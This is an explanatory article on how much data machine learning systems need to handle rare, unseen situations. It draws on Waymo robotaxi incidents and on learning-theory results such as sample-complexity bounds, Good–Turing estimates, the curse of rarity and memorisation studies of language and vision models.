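# Edge-case learning: how much data a machine learning system needs to handle a rare situation it has never seen

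## What an edge case is, and the argument that data cannot cover it

In machine learning, an edge case is a situation that is rare in use and in which a system's usual response may be wrong. Most machine learning systems learn their behaviour from thousands or millions of recorded examples, and edge cases have the fewest. People, by contrast, often cope with an unprecedented situation the first time they meet it. Edge-case learning concerns how much data, and what kind, a system needs before it can handle a rare situation it has never met. Most of the public evidence comes from self-driving cars, because they fail in the street, where bystanders film them and regulators keep records.

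### A traffic break on Interstate 280

Police in California sometimes use a "traffic break" to empty a stretch of freeway, for instance so that they can remove debris. A patrol car turns on its lights and zigzags slowly across all the lanes so that nobody behind can pass, as the motoring journalist Mack Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

On November 6, 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding traffic back in this way on Interstate 280 in San Francisco when a driverless car from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, tried to pass them. The human drivers stayed behind the patrol cars. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that several officers blocked the Waymo with their cars, and that it then stayed back with the other traffic. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes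 the car edging toward an opening and hesitating, but Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* says it tried to speed past in the left lane, with workers standing on the freeway ahead. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited the incident when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways that month.

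Hogan did not know what a traffic break was when he first met one, soon after moving to California. He was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind the officer, because he reasoned that an officer swerving with his lights on probably did not want to be passed. This is one man's recollection, written after a robot had mishandled a traffic break, so it proves little about drivers in general. But it illustrates the ability in dispute, which is responding sensibly to a situation one has never seen.

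### Learning from examples

A training example is one recorded piece of experience, such as a camera image, a few seconds of driving, or a paragraph of text. Many examples carry a label, the answer the system should produce. An image might be labeled with the word "pedestrian" and a box around the figure, and a stretch of driving with the path that a human driver took. Training makes many small adjustments to the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, each bringing the output a little closer to the labels.

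No two moments on the road are identical, so a driving model that only looked up stored answers would fail almost at once. It has to generalise, which means giving correct outputs for inputs that were not among its training examples. The training distribution is the mix of situations, each with its own frequency, from which engineers draw those examples. A model that has learned well from one sample of this mix usually does well on a fresh sample. An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike anything the mix would be likely to produce, and a good score on ordinary inputs does not guarantee that the model will handle it correctly.

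*Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* (2023), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, reprints a 2016 interview in which he made this dependence his main complaint. He said that cars that drove well in clear weather in Palo Alto had trouble with snow, rain and anything else they had not encountered. In the 2023 essay, he acknowledged that snow and rain had become less of a problem. Rain stops being an edge case once there are enough recordings of it, so the argument over edge cases is about situations for which nobody can gather that many recordings.

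Researchers use "shots" to count the examples a learner has seen of a new task or class. Handling it with no examples is called zero-shot, with one example one-shot, and with a handful few-shot. Hogan's first traffic break was zero-shot. The count leaves out background data, which is everything the learner took in beforehand. Hogan's included years of driving and a lifetime of dealing with other people.

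### Rare, never seen, hard, dangerous

People who talk about edge cases tend to conflate four properties. A situation can be rare, missing from the training data, hard for the system, or dangerous, and none of these implies any of the others.

Ed Olson, chief executive of the autonomous vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. That sight is rare and may well be missing from the data, but Olson thinks general-purpose vision software handles odd appearances fairly well. Freeway construction zones, by contrast, were hard and dangerous without being rare. They are a daily feature of American freeways, as TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* pointed out in June 2026, yet Waymo's cars had driven into them 13 times. Speed raises the danger of a common situation as much as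 that of a rare one. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineering director, noted that collisions are more severe on freeways than on surface streets.

Whether a failure counts as an edge case affects how to explain it. After a Waymo drove around a stopped school bus in September 2025, the company's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called the event an edge case, as Baron reported. A few months later, Tech Brew described trouble around school buses as too common to count as one. A shortage of examples may explain the failure if Mawakana is right, but not if Tech Brew is, because Waymo could then have had plenty of examples.

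Rarity also depends on where someone drives and how much. Jalopnik calls traffic breaks pretty common in California, but Hogan had never heard of them before he moved there. A fleet also meets events that a single driver never will. Waymo told CBS News that it serves over half a million trips a week. If some kind of event occurred on one trip in ten million, the fleet would meet it about once every twenty weeks. If ten thousand different kinds of event were each that rare, together they would come up on one trip in a thousand, or some five hundred times a week. Engineers use the term "long tail" for this pattern of many kinds of situation that are each very rare but together occur often.

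In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) think that dangerous driving events are hard to learn because they are rare, whatever the shape of their distribution, and that the phrase "long tail" has misled people about this. The events occur within an enormous space of weather, road layouts and human behaviour, so nearly all recorded driving contains very little information about them. A single kind of rare event would pose the same difficulty. Having ten thousand kinds adds another, because nobody can list them all.

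### Three ways of being new

"Never seen" needs the same care, because it covers at least three things:

- **A known kind that is missing from the data.** Engineers can name it, a tornado crossing the road for instance, but they have no recordings. They do know what to stage or simulate.
- **A new combination of familiar parts.** Each object in the scene is common in the data and the arrangement is not.
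- **A wholly new kind.** Before rental electric scooters spread through cities in the late 2010s, an engineer drawing up a list of road users had little reason to include them.

Whether a case counts as novel depends partly on how one describes it. In 2023 a driverless car got stuck in wet concrete in San Francisco. Marcus called this a novel edge case, but one could also describe it as a combination of roadworks and a soft surface.

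A car's driving system can respond correctly to something new even if it misjudges what it is. Suppose a self-driving car encounters a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume. Because the figure has a tail and doesn't have a human outline, the vision system may not assign it to any class. But it is still a large object moving near the road, and the usual response to such an object, slowing down and leaving it room, is correct here.

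The traffic break, by contrast, is made up of familiar parts: patrol cars, flashing lights, slow traffic and a gap in the left lane. In most arrangements of those parts, moving over is correct. The California DMV tells drivers in its handbook to move over and slow down when they approach a stationary emergency vehicle with its hazard lights flashing. But in a traffic break, the gap exists because the officer has not yet swung back across it, and a driver who moves into it defeats the purpose of the manoeuvre. Waymo had not answered questions about the incident when Police1 reported it, so this account of the error is inferred from how the car moved.

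Something similar had happened on the same freeway a year earlier. On August 30, 2025, a grass fire closed Interstate 280 in Woodside, and officers escorted stranded drivers the wrong way back along it to an exit. One of the stranded cars was a Waymo, and an officer had to take over from its software, according to The Almanac's *Officer steers wayward Waymo to safety after highway fire* (2025). Driving the wrong way on a freeway is normally among the worst things a car can do, but it was correct that afternoon because a police officer had directed it.

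The amount of data a model needs for a rare situation depends on whether the right action differs from the one in the nearest familiar case, and only indirectly on how strange the situation looks. Let $a^*(x)$ be the right action in a new situation $x$, and let $x'$ be the familiar situation that the model treats as most similar to it. With no information specific to $x$, the model will do roughly what it learned to do in $x'$. If $a^*(x) = a^*(x')$, it needs no examples of $x$. If the two actions differ, it has to learn the difference from examples of $x$, get it from an explicit rule, or infer it from other things it has learned.

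"Nearest" here means nearest by the model's internal measure, which engineers cannot simply read off. A patrol car weaving to hold traffic back and one weaving through traffic to reach a crash may look much alike to a model, though a driver should treat them differently. A model can also go wrong before it chooses an action. In its June 2026 recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its cars had entered freeway construction zones because they sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. More pictures of cones might fix the recognition failure, but pictures alone would not correct the misplaced priority, which is a usual response applied in the wrong situation.

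### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on data comes down to this:

1. A statistical learner needs many examples of a kind of situation before it handles that kind reliably.
2. Rare dangerous situations supply few examples or none.
3. People manage with few or none, because they reason from general knowledge.
4. Current systems do not reason in this way.

Therefore more ordinary data will not make current systems safe in rare cases.

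Marcus has made this whole argument, using a parade as his example. A person with hardly any experience of parades sees the crowd, decides it is best to wait a while, and stops. A self-driving car may handle the crowd too, or it may be unable to match the mass of bodies to what it has stored about individual pedestrians. In 2016 Marcus described these systems as just memorising things, and in 2023 he argued that passengers' safety still depended too much on what happened to be in the data and too little on reasoning. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a closely related argument in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, connecting the long tail with machines' lack of common sense.

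Liu and Feng quantify the premises about data. In the perception tasks that matter for safety, common cases often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while the usual techniques for imbalanced data work at ratios below about a thousand to one. They also prove, under stated assumptions, that rarity makes the learning signal noisier. They add that as a car gets safer, it meets fewer dangerous events and so has less to learn from. People, they observe, typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours. Their tone differs from Marcus's on the fourth premise. They list better reasoning as one of three remedies to pursue, and think that large language models and vision-language models are promising for it, though such models still produce confident falsehoods.

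Each premise has its opponents. Robotaxi companies mostly challenge the second, that examples are scarce, by finding or generating more of them. Before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, it gathered examples from millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads, and generated variations by changing the weather or the behaviour of other vehicles, according to the article *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. It also worked with the Highway Patrol on protocols. Kreitmann told reporters then that his team had studied freeway construction, law enforcement and other hazards, and had made sure the cars could handle them all. Motional, another robotaxi company, searches for rare examples in the data it already has. Its chief executive, Laura Major, said that less than 1% of the driving data its fleet collects is useful, and the company built a tool to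 find it.

Waymo had worked on handling police activity on freeways, which makes the Interstate 280 incident harder to interpret. The company may have had few examples of traffic breaks, or many that did not generalize to this one, and it is unclear from the published accounts which was the case. The incident is good evidence that preparation can leave gaps, but we can infer little from it about how many examples would have closed them.

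Olson disputes the first premise, or at least that it applies to every system. He compares collecting every edge case to a game of Pokémon, and says it works badly because new situations keep turning up. He told Tech Brew that rote memorisation takes hundreds of millions of miles, but that a system that models how the world works and how people behave in it would need far less. Few-shot learning systems can also pick up new classes from a handful of examples after training on large amounts of other data, so how much a learner needs "of a kind" depends on what it has already learned. It also depends on how reliable the system must be. Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels edge-case data, said many traditional carmakers have learned that the bar is closer to 99.997% than to 99.9%, which would allow about 3% as many failures.

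Olson agrees with Marcus on the third premise. He credits a 16-year-old fresh from driver's education with a "superpower", the ability to reason through situations never met before. Traffic breaks give some reason for caution about this claim. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine for managers of company vehicles, warned that drivers near a traffic break sometimes become confused, and showed a video in which one nearly hits the patrol car from behind. And not every driver who responds correctly does so by reasoning. In 2010 the magazine passed on advice about traffic breaks from the state's driver handbook, and it later listed the DMV's instruction not to drive past the patrol vehicle. California DMV's *Section 7* (2020), the current handbook's chapter on sharing the road, includes a more general rule that would also work, that drivers must obey an officer even when the order conflicts with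 signs, signals or laws. A person who has read that rule needs no examples of traffic breaks, but does need to recognize that an officer zigzagging a patrol car is giving an order.

The fourth premise is the most likely to become outdated. Jeremy Carlson, who leads research on autonomous driving at S&P Global Mobility, told Tech Brew that models trained end to end, from sensor input to driving path, give a vehicle more reasoning. He cited Alpamayo, a set of driving models and simulation tools that Nvidia announced in January 2026. His remarks, like Olson's, are forecasts, and Olson runs a company that competes in this technology. Neither their forecasts nor Marcus's 2023 verdict, which was about an earlier generation of systems, can substitute for tests.

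Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion applies only to ordinary data, the kind that accumulates as cars drive about, and not to data that engineers select, stage or simulate. The argument also depends on the assumption that a system must handle a rare situation to be safe in it, but sometimes the system only needs to notice that something is odd and do less. A car behind a line of patrol cars would have been fine if it had merely kept pace with the traffic around it. In other situations, doing less causes its own problems. Marcus describes ten driverless cars that lost contact with their control centre in 2023 and stalled in the middle of a busy street.

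## How many examples a statistical learner needs for a rare case

The first two premises of the argument against relying on data are that a learner needs many examples and that rare situations supply few. Elementary probability can put numbers on both. Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given error with a given confidence. The simplest result about it is a good place to start because it is easy to read too much into that result.

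### What a guarantee about average error covers

Suppose a learner must choose one rule from a finite list $H$, where each rule gives an answer for every possible input. Suppose also that one rule on the list is always right, that the examples are independent draws from the training distribution, and that the learner picks some rule that agrees with all of them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen rule will be wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new draws from the same distribution, as long as the number of examples $m$ satisfies

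$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $|H|$ is the number of rules on the list, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerable error, $\delta$ is the chance that an unlucky sample misleads the learner, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm.

The proof bounds the chance that a bad rule, one with a true error above $\varepsilon$, gets all $m$ examples right. Such a rule gets a random example right with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so it gets all $m$ right with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The list holds at most $|H|$ bad rules, so the chance that any of them gets all $m$ right is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Requiring this to be no more than $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the formula.

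Suppose the list has $2^{100}$ rules, one for every setting of a hundred on-off switches, and $\delta$ is 0.05. Then $\ln|H|$ is about 69.3 and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3.0. The learner needs about 7,200 examples for an error of 1%, and about 72 million for an error of one in a million. The length of the list has little effect because the number of examples depends only on its logarithm. But that number is inversely proportional to the error, so an error 10,000 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many examples.

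But $\varepsilon$ is an average over the whole training distribution, so it can be small even if the learner always fails on rare events. The ten thousand kinds of event discussed earlier each occur on one trip in ten million, and together on one trip in a thousand. A rule that always failed on them but was right about everything else would have an error of 0.1%, a tenth of what the 1% guarantee allows. In general, a learner can meet that guarantee and still fail every time on any one kind of event rarer than 1 in 100, or on all such kinds at once if together they make up no more than 1% of cases.

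If a rare kind has probability $p$ and the rule fails on a fraction $q$ of its instances, those failures add $pq$ to the average error. The guarantee bounds the average error by $\varepsilon$, so we know only that $q \le \varepsilon/p$. For a kind with $p = 10^{-6}$, even the guarantee that took 72 million examples allows the rule to fail on every instance ($q = 1$). Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 1% on that kind requires lowering the bound on average error to $10^{-8}$, which takes about 7.2 billion examples.

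Those 7.2 billion examples would include about 7,200 of the rare kind. The formula applies to whatever distribution the examples come from, so if engineers could draw examples from the rare kind alone, 7,200 would be enough for a 1% error on it. They need the rest only because they can't collect the rare examples separately.

The formula gives a number of examples that is enough, but fewer may do, so it doesn't prove that a learner needs thousands of examples of each kind. It allows for the worst rule that fits the data, and leaves out whatever leads real learners to sensible rules. For a neural network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each, which has $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, the formula gives about 1.1 trillion examples at 1% error, though networks of that size often manage with far fewer. The formula can also give too low a number, because it assumes that the examples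 are independent. The hundreds of frames in a minute of video, for example, provide far less information than hundreds of independent examples.

### Waiting for a rare event to turn up

The second claim, about scarcity, is on firmer ground. If an event has probability $p$ on each trip, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent trips is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-pn}.$$

If a rare event has probability $p$ of happening on each trip, it takes about $3/p$ trips to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Seeing it $k$ times takes $k/p$ trips on average.

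Waymo's fleet would encounter an event that occurs on one trip in ten million once every twenty weeks on average, but there is a 37% chance that it would not encounter one in a given twenty weeks. It would need sixty weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. Collecting a hundred examples would take about 38 years, and collecting 7,200 would take nearly 2,800 years. A fleet ten times the size would need a tenth of the time, which would make it feasible to collect a hundred examples but not 7,200.

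Fatal crashes are even rarer per mile. Liu and Feng estimate in their 2022 preprint on the curse of rarity that autonomous vehicles as safe as human drivers would travel about 100 million miles per fatal event. By the $3/p$ rule, a developer would need about 300 million miles for a 95% chance of recording at least one.

These calculations use a single fixed value for $p$. Real events cluster by place and season, so a fleet that drives 300 million miles in Phoenix may collect no examples of black ice. A developer who wants an example from each city has to keep collecting data in each one until the event occurs there.

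### The kinds that have not appeared yet

The calculation above is for an event that someone has already named. Much of the difficulty with the long tail comes from events that nobody has thought to look for, and for those the useful quantity is the missing mass: the total probability of all kinds of situation that have not yet appeared in the data. If kind $i$ has probability $p_i$, it is still unseen after $n$ observations with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, so the expected missing mass is

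$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n.$$

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the missing mass without requiring a list of the unseen kinds. If $N_1$ kinds have appeared exactly once among $n$ observations, the estimate is $N_1/n$. It works because kind $i$, which has probability $p_i$, appears exactly once with probability $np_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by $n$ gives $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, which is exactly the expected missing mass after $n-1$ observations. Less formally, an event that is the only one of its kind in the log would have been a surprise whenever it came, so the share of such events estimates how often the next event will be a surprise.

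Here is an example with made-up but not unreasonable numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare event, and each occurs once per billion miles. Together they occur once every 100,000 miles, so a fleet that has driven 200 million miles has encountered about 2,000 rare events. The probability that any particular kind is still unseen is $e^{-0.2}$, or about 82%. That leaves about 8,200 unseen kinds, and one of them occurs about every 120,000 miles.

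| Miles driven | Share of kinds still unseen | Average distance to the next event of an unseen kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100,000 miles |
| 200 million | 82% | 122,000 miles |
| 1 billion | 37% | 272,000 miles |
| 3 billion | 5% | 2.0 million miles |
| 5 billion | 0.7% | 14.8 million miles |

The first 200 million miles barely reduce the rate at which new kinds appear. An engineer who didn't know there were 10,000 kinds could still estimate this rate from the log. The log would contain about 1,640 kinds that had occurred exactly once, and dividing 1,640 by 200 million miles gives one new kind every 122,000 miles, the same answer as before.

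The example is optimistic in assuming that all the kinds are equally rare. Under that assumption, the missing mass eventually falls quickly, as the last rows of the table show. If some kinds occur once per billion miles, others once per ten billion, and so on, the fleet encounters all the more common kinds but keeps finding new ones among the rarer kinds.

In another respect, the example is too pessimistic, because a new kind of event causes a failure only if the usual response to it is wrong. If slowing down and leaving room were correct for 99% of the unseen kinds, then after 200 million miles the fleet would meet a dangerous surprise about every 12 million miles rather than every 120,000. The answer also depends on how finely one divides events into kinds. If an engineer counts every costume as a separate kind of pedestrian, the missing mass will be very large, but most of it will be harmless.

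### Noise in the training signal

Ordinary examples in the training data can mask the effect of rare ones. Training uses a batch of examples to estimate a gradient, which is the direction and amount by which to adjust each parameter. The theorem behind the "curse of rarity" concerns the noise in this estimate.

Take one parameter, and let $Y$ be the gradient from a single random example. The usual estimate is the average of $Y$ over $n$ examples. Liu and Feng split all situations into rare safety-critical events $B$, with probability $p$, and ordinary events $A$. They compare the usual estimate with one that sets the contribution of every ordinary example to zero and still divides by $n$. They make two assumptions, in which $\mathbb{1}_A$ equals 1 for an ordinary event and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{1}_B$ does the same for a rare one:

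$$E[Y\,\mathbb{1}_A] = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad E[Y^2\,\mathbb{1}_B] = p\,E[Y^2].$$

The first means that the gradients from ordinary examples cancel out on average. The second means that the average squared gradient is the same for rare events as for events in general.

The first assumption implies that both estimates are right on average. If $g = E[Y]$ is the true gradient, one term in the usual estimate has variance $E[Y^2] - g^2$. One term in the estimate that keeps only rare events has variance $pE[Y^2] - g^2$, which is at most $p$ times the variance of the usual one.

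Liu and Feng write this factor as $10^r$, where they call $r = -\log_{10}p$ the rarity. An event with a chance of one in a thousand has a rarity of 3, and one with a chance of one in a million has a rarity of 6. They describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, but because rarity is a logarithm, $10^r$ equals $1/p$, and an event one-tenth as likely makes the factor ten times as large. The 2022 preprint has the same theorem with the factor written directly as one over the proportion of rare events.

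The theorem is about the variance of the usual estimate divided by the variance of the estimate that keeps only rare events. Liu and Feng conclude that the noise itself grows as events become rarer, arguing that rarity hardly affects the second variance. But if the typical size of gradients doesn't depend on $p$, the second variance falls roughly in proportion to $p$ while the first stays level, so the ratio grows without any increase in the noise. The true gradient also shrinks, so the noise grows relative to the signal.

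We can calculate this relative error. Let $b$ be the average gradient among rare events and $s^2$ the average squared gradient, so that $g = pb$. Dividing the standard deviation of each estimate by $|g|$ gives, for small $p$,

$$\text{all data: } \frac{s}{|b|}\cdot\frac{1}{p\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{rare events only: } \frac{s}{|b|}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

In the best case, all the rare examples agree and $s = |b|$. With $p = 10^{-6}$, getting the relative error down to 10% then takes $10^{14}$ examples if one uses all the data, and $10^8$ if one discards the ordinary examples. But $np$ is the expected number of rare examples, and a relative error of 10% still requires a hundred of them. Discarding ordinary examples removes their noise but doesn't produce more rare ones, so the fleet must still record a hundred million situations to find a hundred rare ones. Engineers can also reweight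 the rare examples they have or simulate new ones, as a later section discusses.

Liu and Feng say that neither of the two assumptions has to hold exactly. Their main illustration is training simulated traffic to behave dangerously around a car under test, which is a different task from training a model to drive. Ordinary stretches of driving contain almost no information about how to behave dangerously, so the first assumption is reasonable there. They defend the second as roughly true at the start of training, when the parameters are random. But when a model is learning to drive, ordinary examples contribute most to the gradient at the start of training, which breaks the first assumption. Late in training the ordinary gradients roughly cancel, but most of them are also small by then, because the model already handles those cases. They therefore add less noise than the theorem implies, and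 the advantage of discarding them is smaller than $1/p$. The more important result, the dependence on the number of rare examples, still holds.

What counts as rare is also partly a choice. Liu and Feng warn in the preprint against putting only crashes in $B$, because a model also has to learn from near misses. Near misses are more common than crashes, so including them raises $p$. But they also note that only part of a recording that ends in a crash may be safety-critical, and engineers have to work out which part.

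### When one example is enough

In practice, a learner may need far fewer examples than the hundred it takes to estimate a gradient precisely or the 7,200 that a worst-case formula requires. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, analysed how much a classifier can gain from a single example.

Feldman tried to explain why neural networks fit their training data almost perfectly, including odd and mislabelled examples, when under the traditional theory a learner should ignore such outliers. In his model, each class is a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for instance, include many species in close-up, in foliage and against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare. All members of a subpopulation have the same label, and a learner that labels one member correctly will probably label the others correctly too, which he calls coupling.

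Some subpopulations appear in the training data exactly once. To get such an example right, the learner usually has to memorise its label, which Feldman defines by comparing two training runs:

$$\text{mem} = \Pr[\text{correct on example } i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct on example } i \mid \text{trained without } i].$$

A large value, such as 0.5 or more, means that the rest of the data was not enough to predict the answer. Whether a lone example is worth memorising depends on how common its subpopulation is. If the subpopulation makes up about one part in $n$ of the distribution, where $n$ is the size of the dataset, the learner may well meet another member in use. If the subpopulation is far rarer, the learner gains nothing from memorising the example. The learner cannot distinguish these cases after seeing one example, so its best policy is to memorise every such example.

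Feldman proved that a learner's expected error exceeds the best achievable error by at least $\tau_1$ for each example that it fails to fit and that is the only one from its subpopulation in the training data. Here $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. He worked out a case with 50,000 subpopulations and $n = 50{,}000$ training examples, in which the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulations, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. With ten equally common classes, a learner that does not memorise these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner, whose error is about 15%.

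That 15% follows from the missing mass, the share of new inputs that belong to subpopulations the learner has never seen. If 17% of the examples are singletons, the Good–Turing estimate puts the missing mass at about 17%. The learner can only guess among ten classes on those inputs, so it will get about nine in ten of them wrong, or about 15% of all new inputs.

In Feldman's model, a learner needs only one example of a subpopulation if coupling holds, but it will have none for many subpopulations. Even if a dataset has as many examples as there are subpopulations, a sixth of future inputs will come from subpopulations missing from the dataset.

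Feldman cited evidence from image classifiers trained with strong privacy protection, which prevents them from memorising individual labels. On photographs of house numbers, one set of private models reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same models trained without that protection. On handwritten digits, an easier task, the figures were 98% and 99.2%. He predicted this pattern, but privacy methods also add noise to training, so the lack of memorisation may not account for the whole gap.

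Later work has done more to extend the theory than to test how widely it applies. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, describes an information-theoretic proof that accurate learning on such distributions requires memorising the lone examples, but cautions that it is unclear how far these results apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that a model can handle new combinations of rare examples it has memorised.

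For driving, the number of examples needed depends on coupling, the extent to which learning from one example carries over to similar ones. A single recording of a traffic break would be enough if the model also learned from it how to handle a break at night, in rain, or with two patrol cars instead of one, but nearly useless if the model tied the response to that particular stretch of Interstate 280. Theory cannot determine which will happen, because it depends on what the model has learned from the rest of its training data.

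### How performance varies with frequency in trained models

Researchers can also estimate how many examples a model needs by counting how often something occurs in a training dataset and checking how well the trained model handles it. Two influential studies from before 2025 took this approach, one with facts and the other with images.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of quiz questions. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The 176-billion-parameter language model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and over 55% when there were around ten thousand. The counts were rough; of 300 documents the researchers checked by hand, about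 60% contained information relevant to the question.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether this correlation arose because questions about obscure subjects are harder. They found that people who had the relevant passage in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so those questions are not harder in themselves. They also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the sampled questions that had many relevant documents, but changed little on those that had only a few, because the model had hardly learned those facts even with the documents included.

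They then extrapolated to the model size needed for rare facts. The estimates, a quadrillion parameters in the introduction and over a quintillion in the main analysis, were too large for scaling to be a practical solution. Giving the model a relevant passage worked much better.

In vision, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, examined models such as CLIP, which learns to match images with captions and can then classify images into categories that nobody trained it on specifically. They counted how often 4,029 concepts occurred in the training data of 34 models. Accuracy on a concept rose roughly as the logarithm of its frequency:

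$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + c\,\log_{10}(\text{frequency}).$$

Each equal gain in accuracy therefore takes ten times as many examples as the last. The trend held without the 50 million training images most similar to the test data, and for models trained only on synthetic images.

Much of CLIP's success was on concepts that appeared many times in its training data, so the term "zero-shot" can mislead if it is taken to mean that the model can handle the unfamiliar. Over two-thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the datasets. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest, including the wormsnake and eggnog. On this test, 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The gap was smaller for larger models.

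In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) found that performance on many common Western-centred benchmarks had nearly levelled off at 100 billion examples. Performance was still improving on tests of cultural diversity and on languages with little training data, which they attribute to better coverage of the long tail of rare cases. Adding data therefore keeps improving performance on rarer cases, but benchmarks made up of common cases will not show the improvement.

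Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. They scored each reference for accuracy and relevance, using a verification service that Smith co-founded and that agreed with human reviewers on 94.4% of ratings. For the 16 models in their main analysis, quality followed an S-shaped curve,

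$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ is the number of published works on the topic, a stand-in for its frequency in the training data. These two quantities explained about 60% of the variation. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model whose size was known, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout.

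The ratio of the two coefficients implies that a model with ten times the parameters does as well on a topic with about 1,600 times less literature. Larger models therefore seem to need far fewer examples of a rare topic. But they also tend to have more and better training data, and Smith and colleagues could not separate the two effects, so some of the apparent benefit of size may come from the data.

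A model may answer a question wrongly because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but could not retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated these two possibilities for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could produce it when given the text that preceded it in the original, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without writing out intermediate reasoning.

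The difference between encoding and recall was largest for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones but 63.3% of the obscure ones. Letting the model reason first cut the recall gap between popular and obscure facts from about 21 points to 12.5.

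This substantially revises the earlier view that models simply failed to learn rare facts, but it has two limits. A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as known only if the model got all four answers right, so part of the overall shortfall in recall comes from the definitions. An obscure Wikipedia page is also a different kind of rare case from a traffic break, because developers are likely to include Wikipedia in their training data deliberately, and a fact on a little-read page may appear elsewhere too. Even so, Calderon and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a failure on a rare case always means the data were missing. The model may have been trained on relevant examples and fail to use what it learned because the new situation doesn't resemble them.

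### New combinations of familiar things

Many edge cases consist of common objects in an uncommon arrangement. If a model needed examples of every arrangement, no dataset could be large enough. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, took 21,718 visual concepts from the captions of one dataset, and these can form about 236 million pairs and 1.7 trillion triples. A model that could learn the parts separately and combine them might need no examples of the arrangement.

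Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, found evidence for this second possibility. They chose test photographs whose objects had each appeared in the training data but never all together. When CLIP had to find the photograph that matched a caption, it did about as well on these as on familiar combinations. They could predict its success from the geometric mean of the individual objects' frequencies, so a single rare object lowers the predicted success for the whole photograph. This qualifies the result of Udandarao and colleagues, because a new combination need not be hard if its parts are common.

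Qu and Xie reached a less encouraging conclusion. They measured how much more often two concepts $a$ and $b$ occur together than they would by chance, using the pointwise mutual information

$$\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

They then generated images of object pairs across the whole range and asked CLIP to name one of the two objects. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pairs least associated in the training data than for the 5% most associated. A much larger version of CLIP reduced this gap only from 14.8 points to 13.4. Pasting a small picture of an unrelated object into an ordinary photograph lowered accuracy by up to 10 points. Further training on such edited photographs nearly closed the gap for new photographs edited in the same way, but made almost no difference on the generated images.

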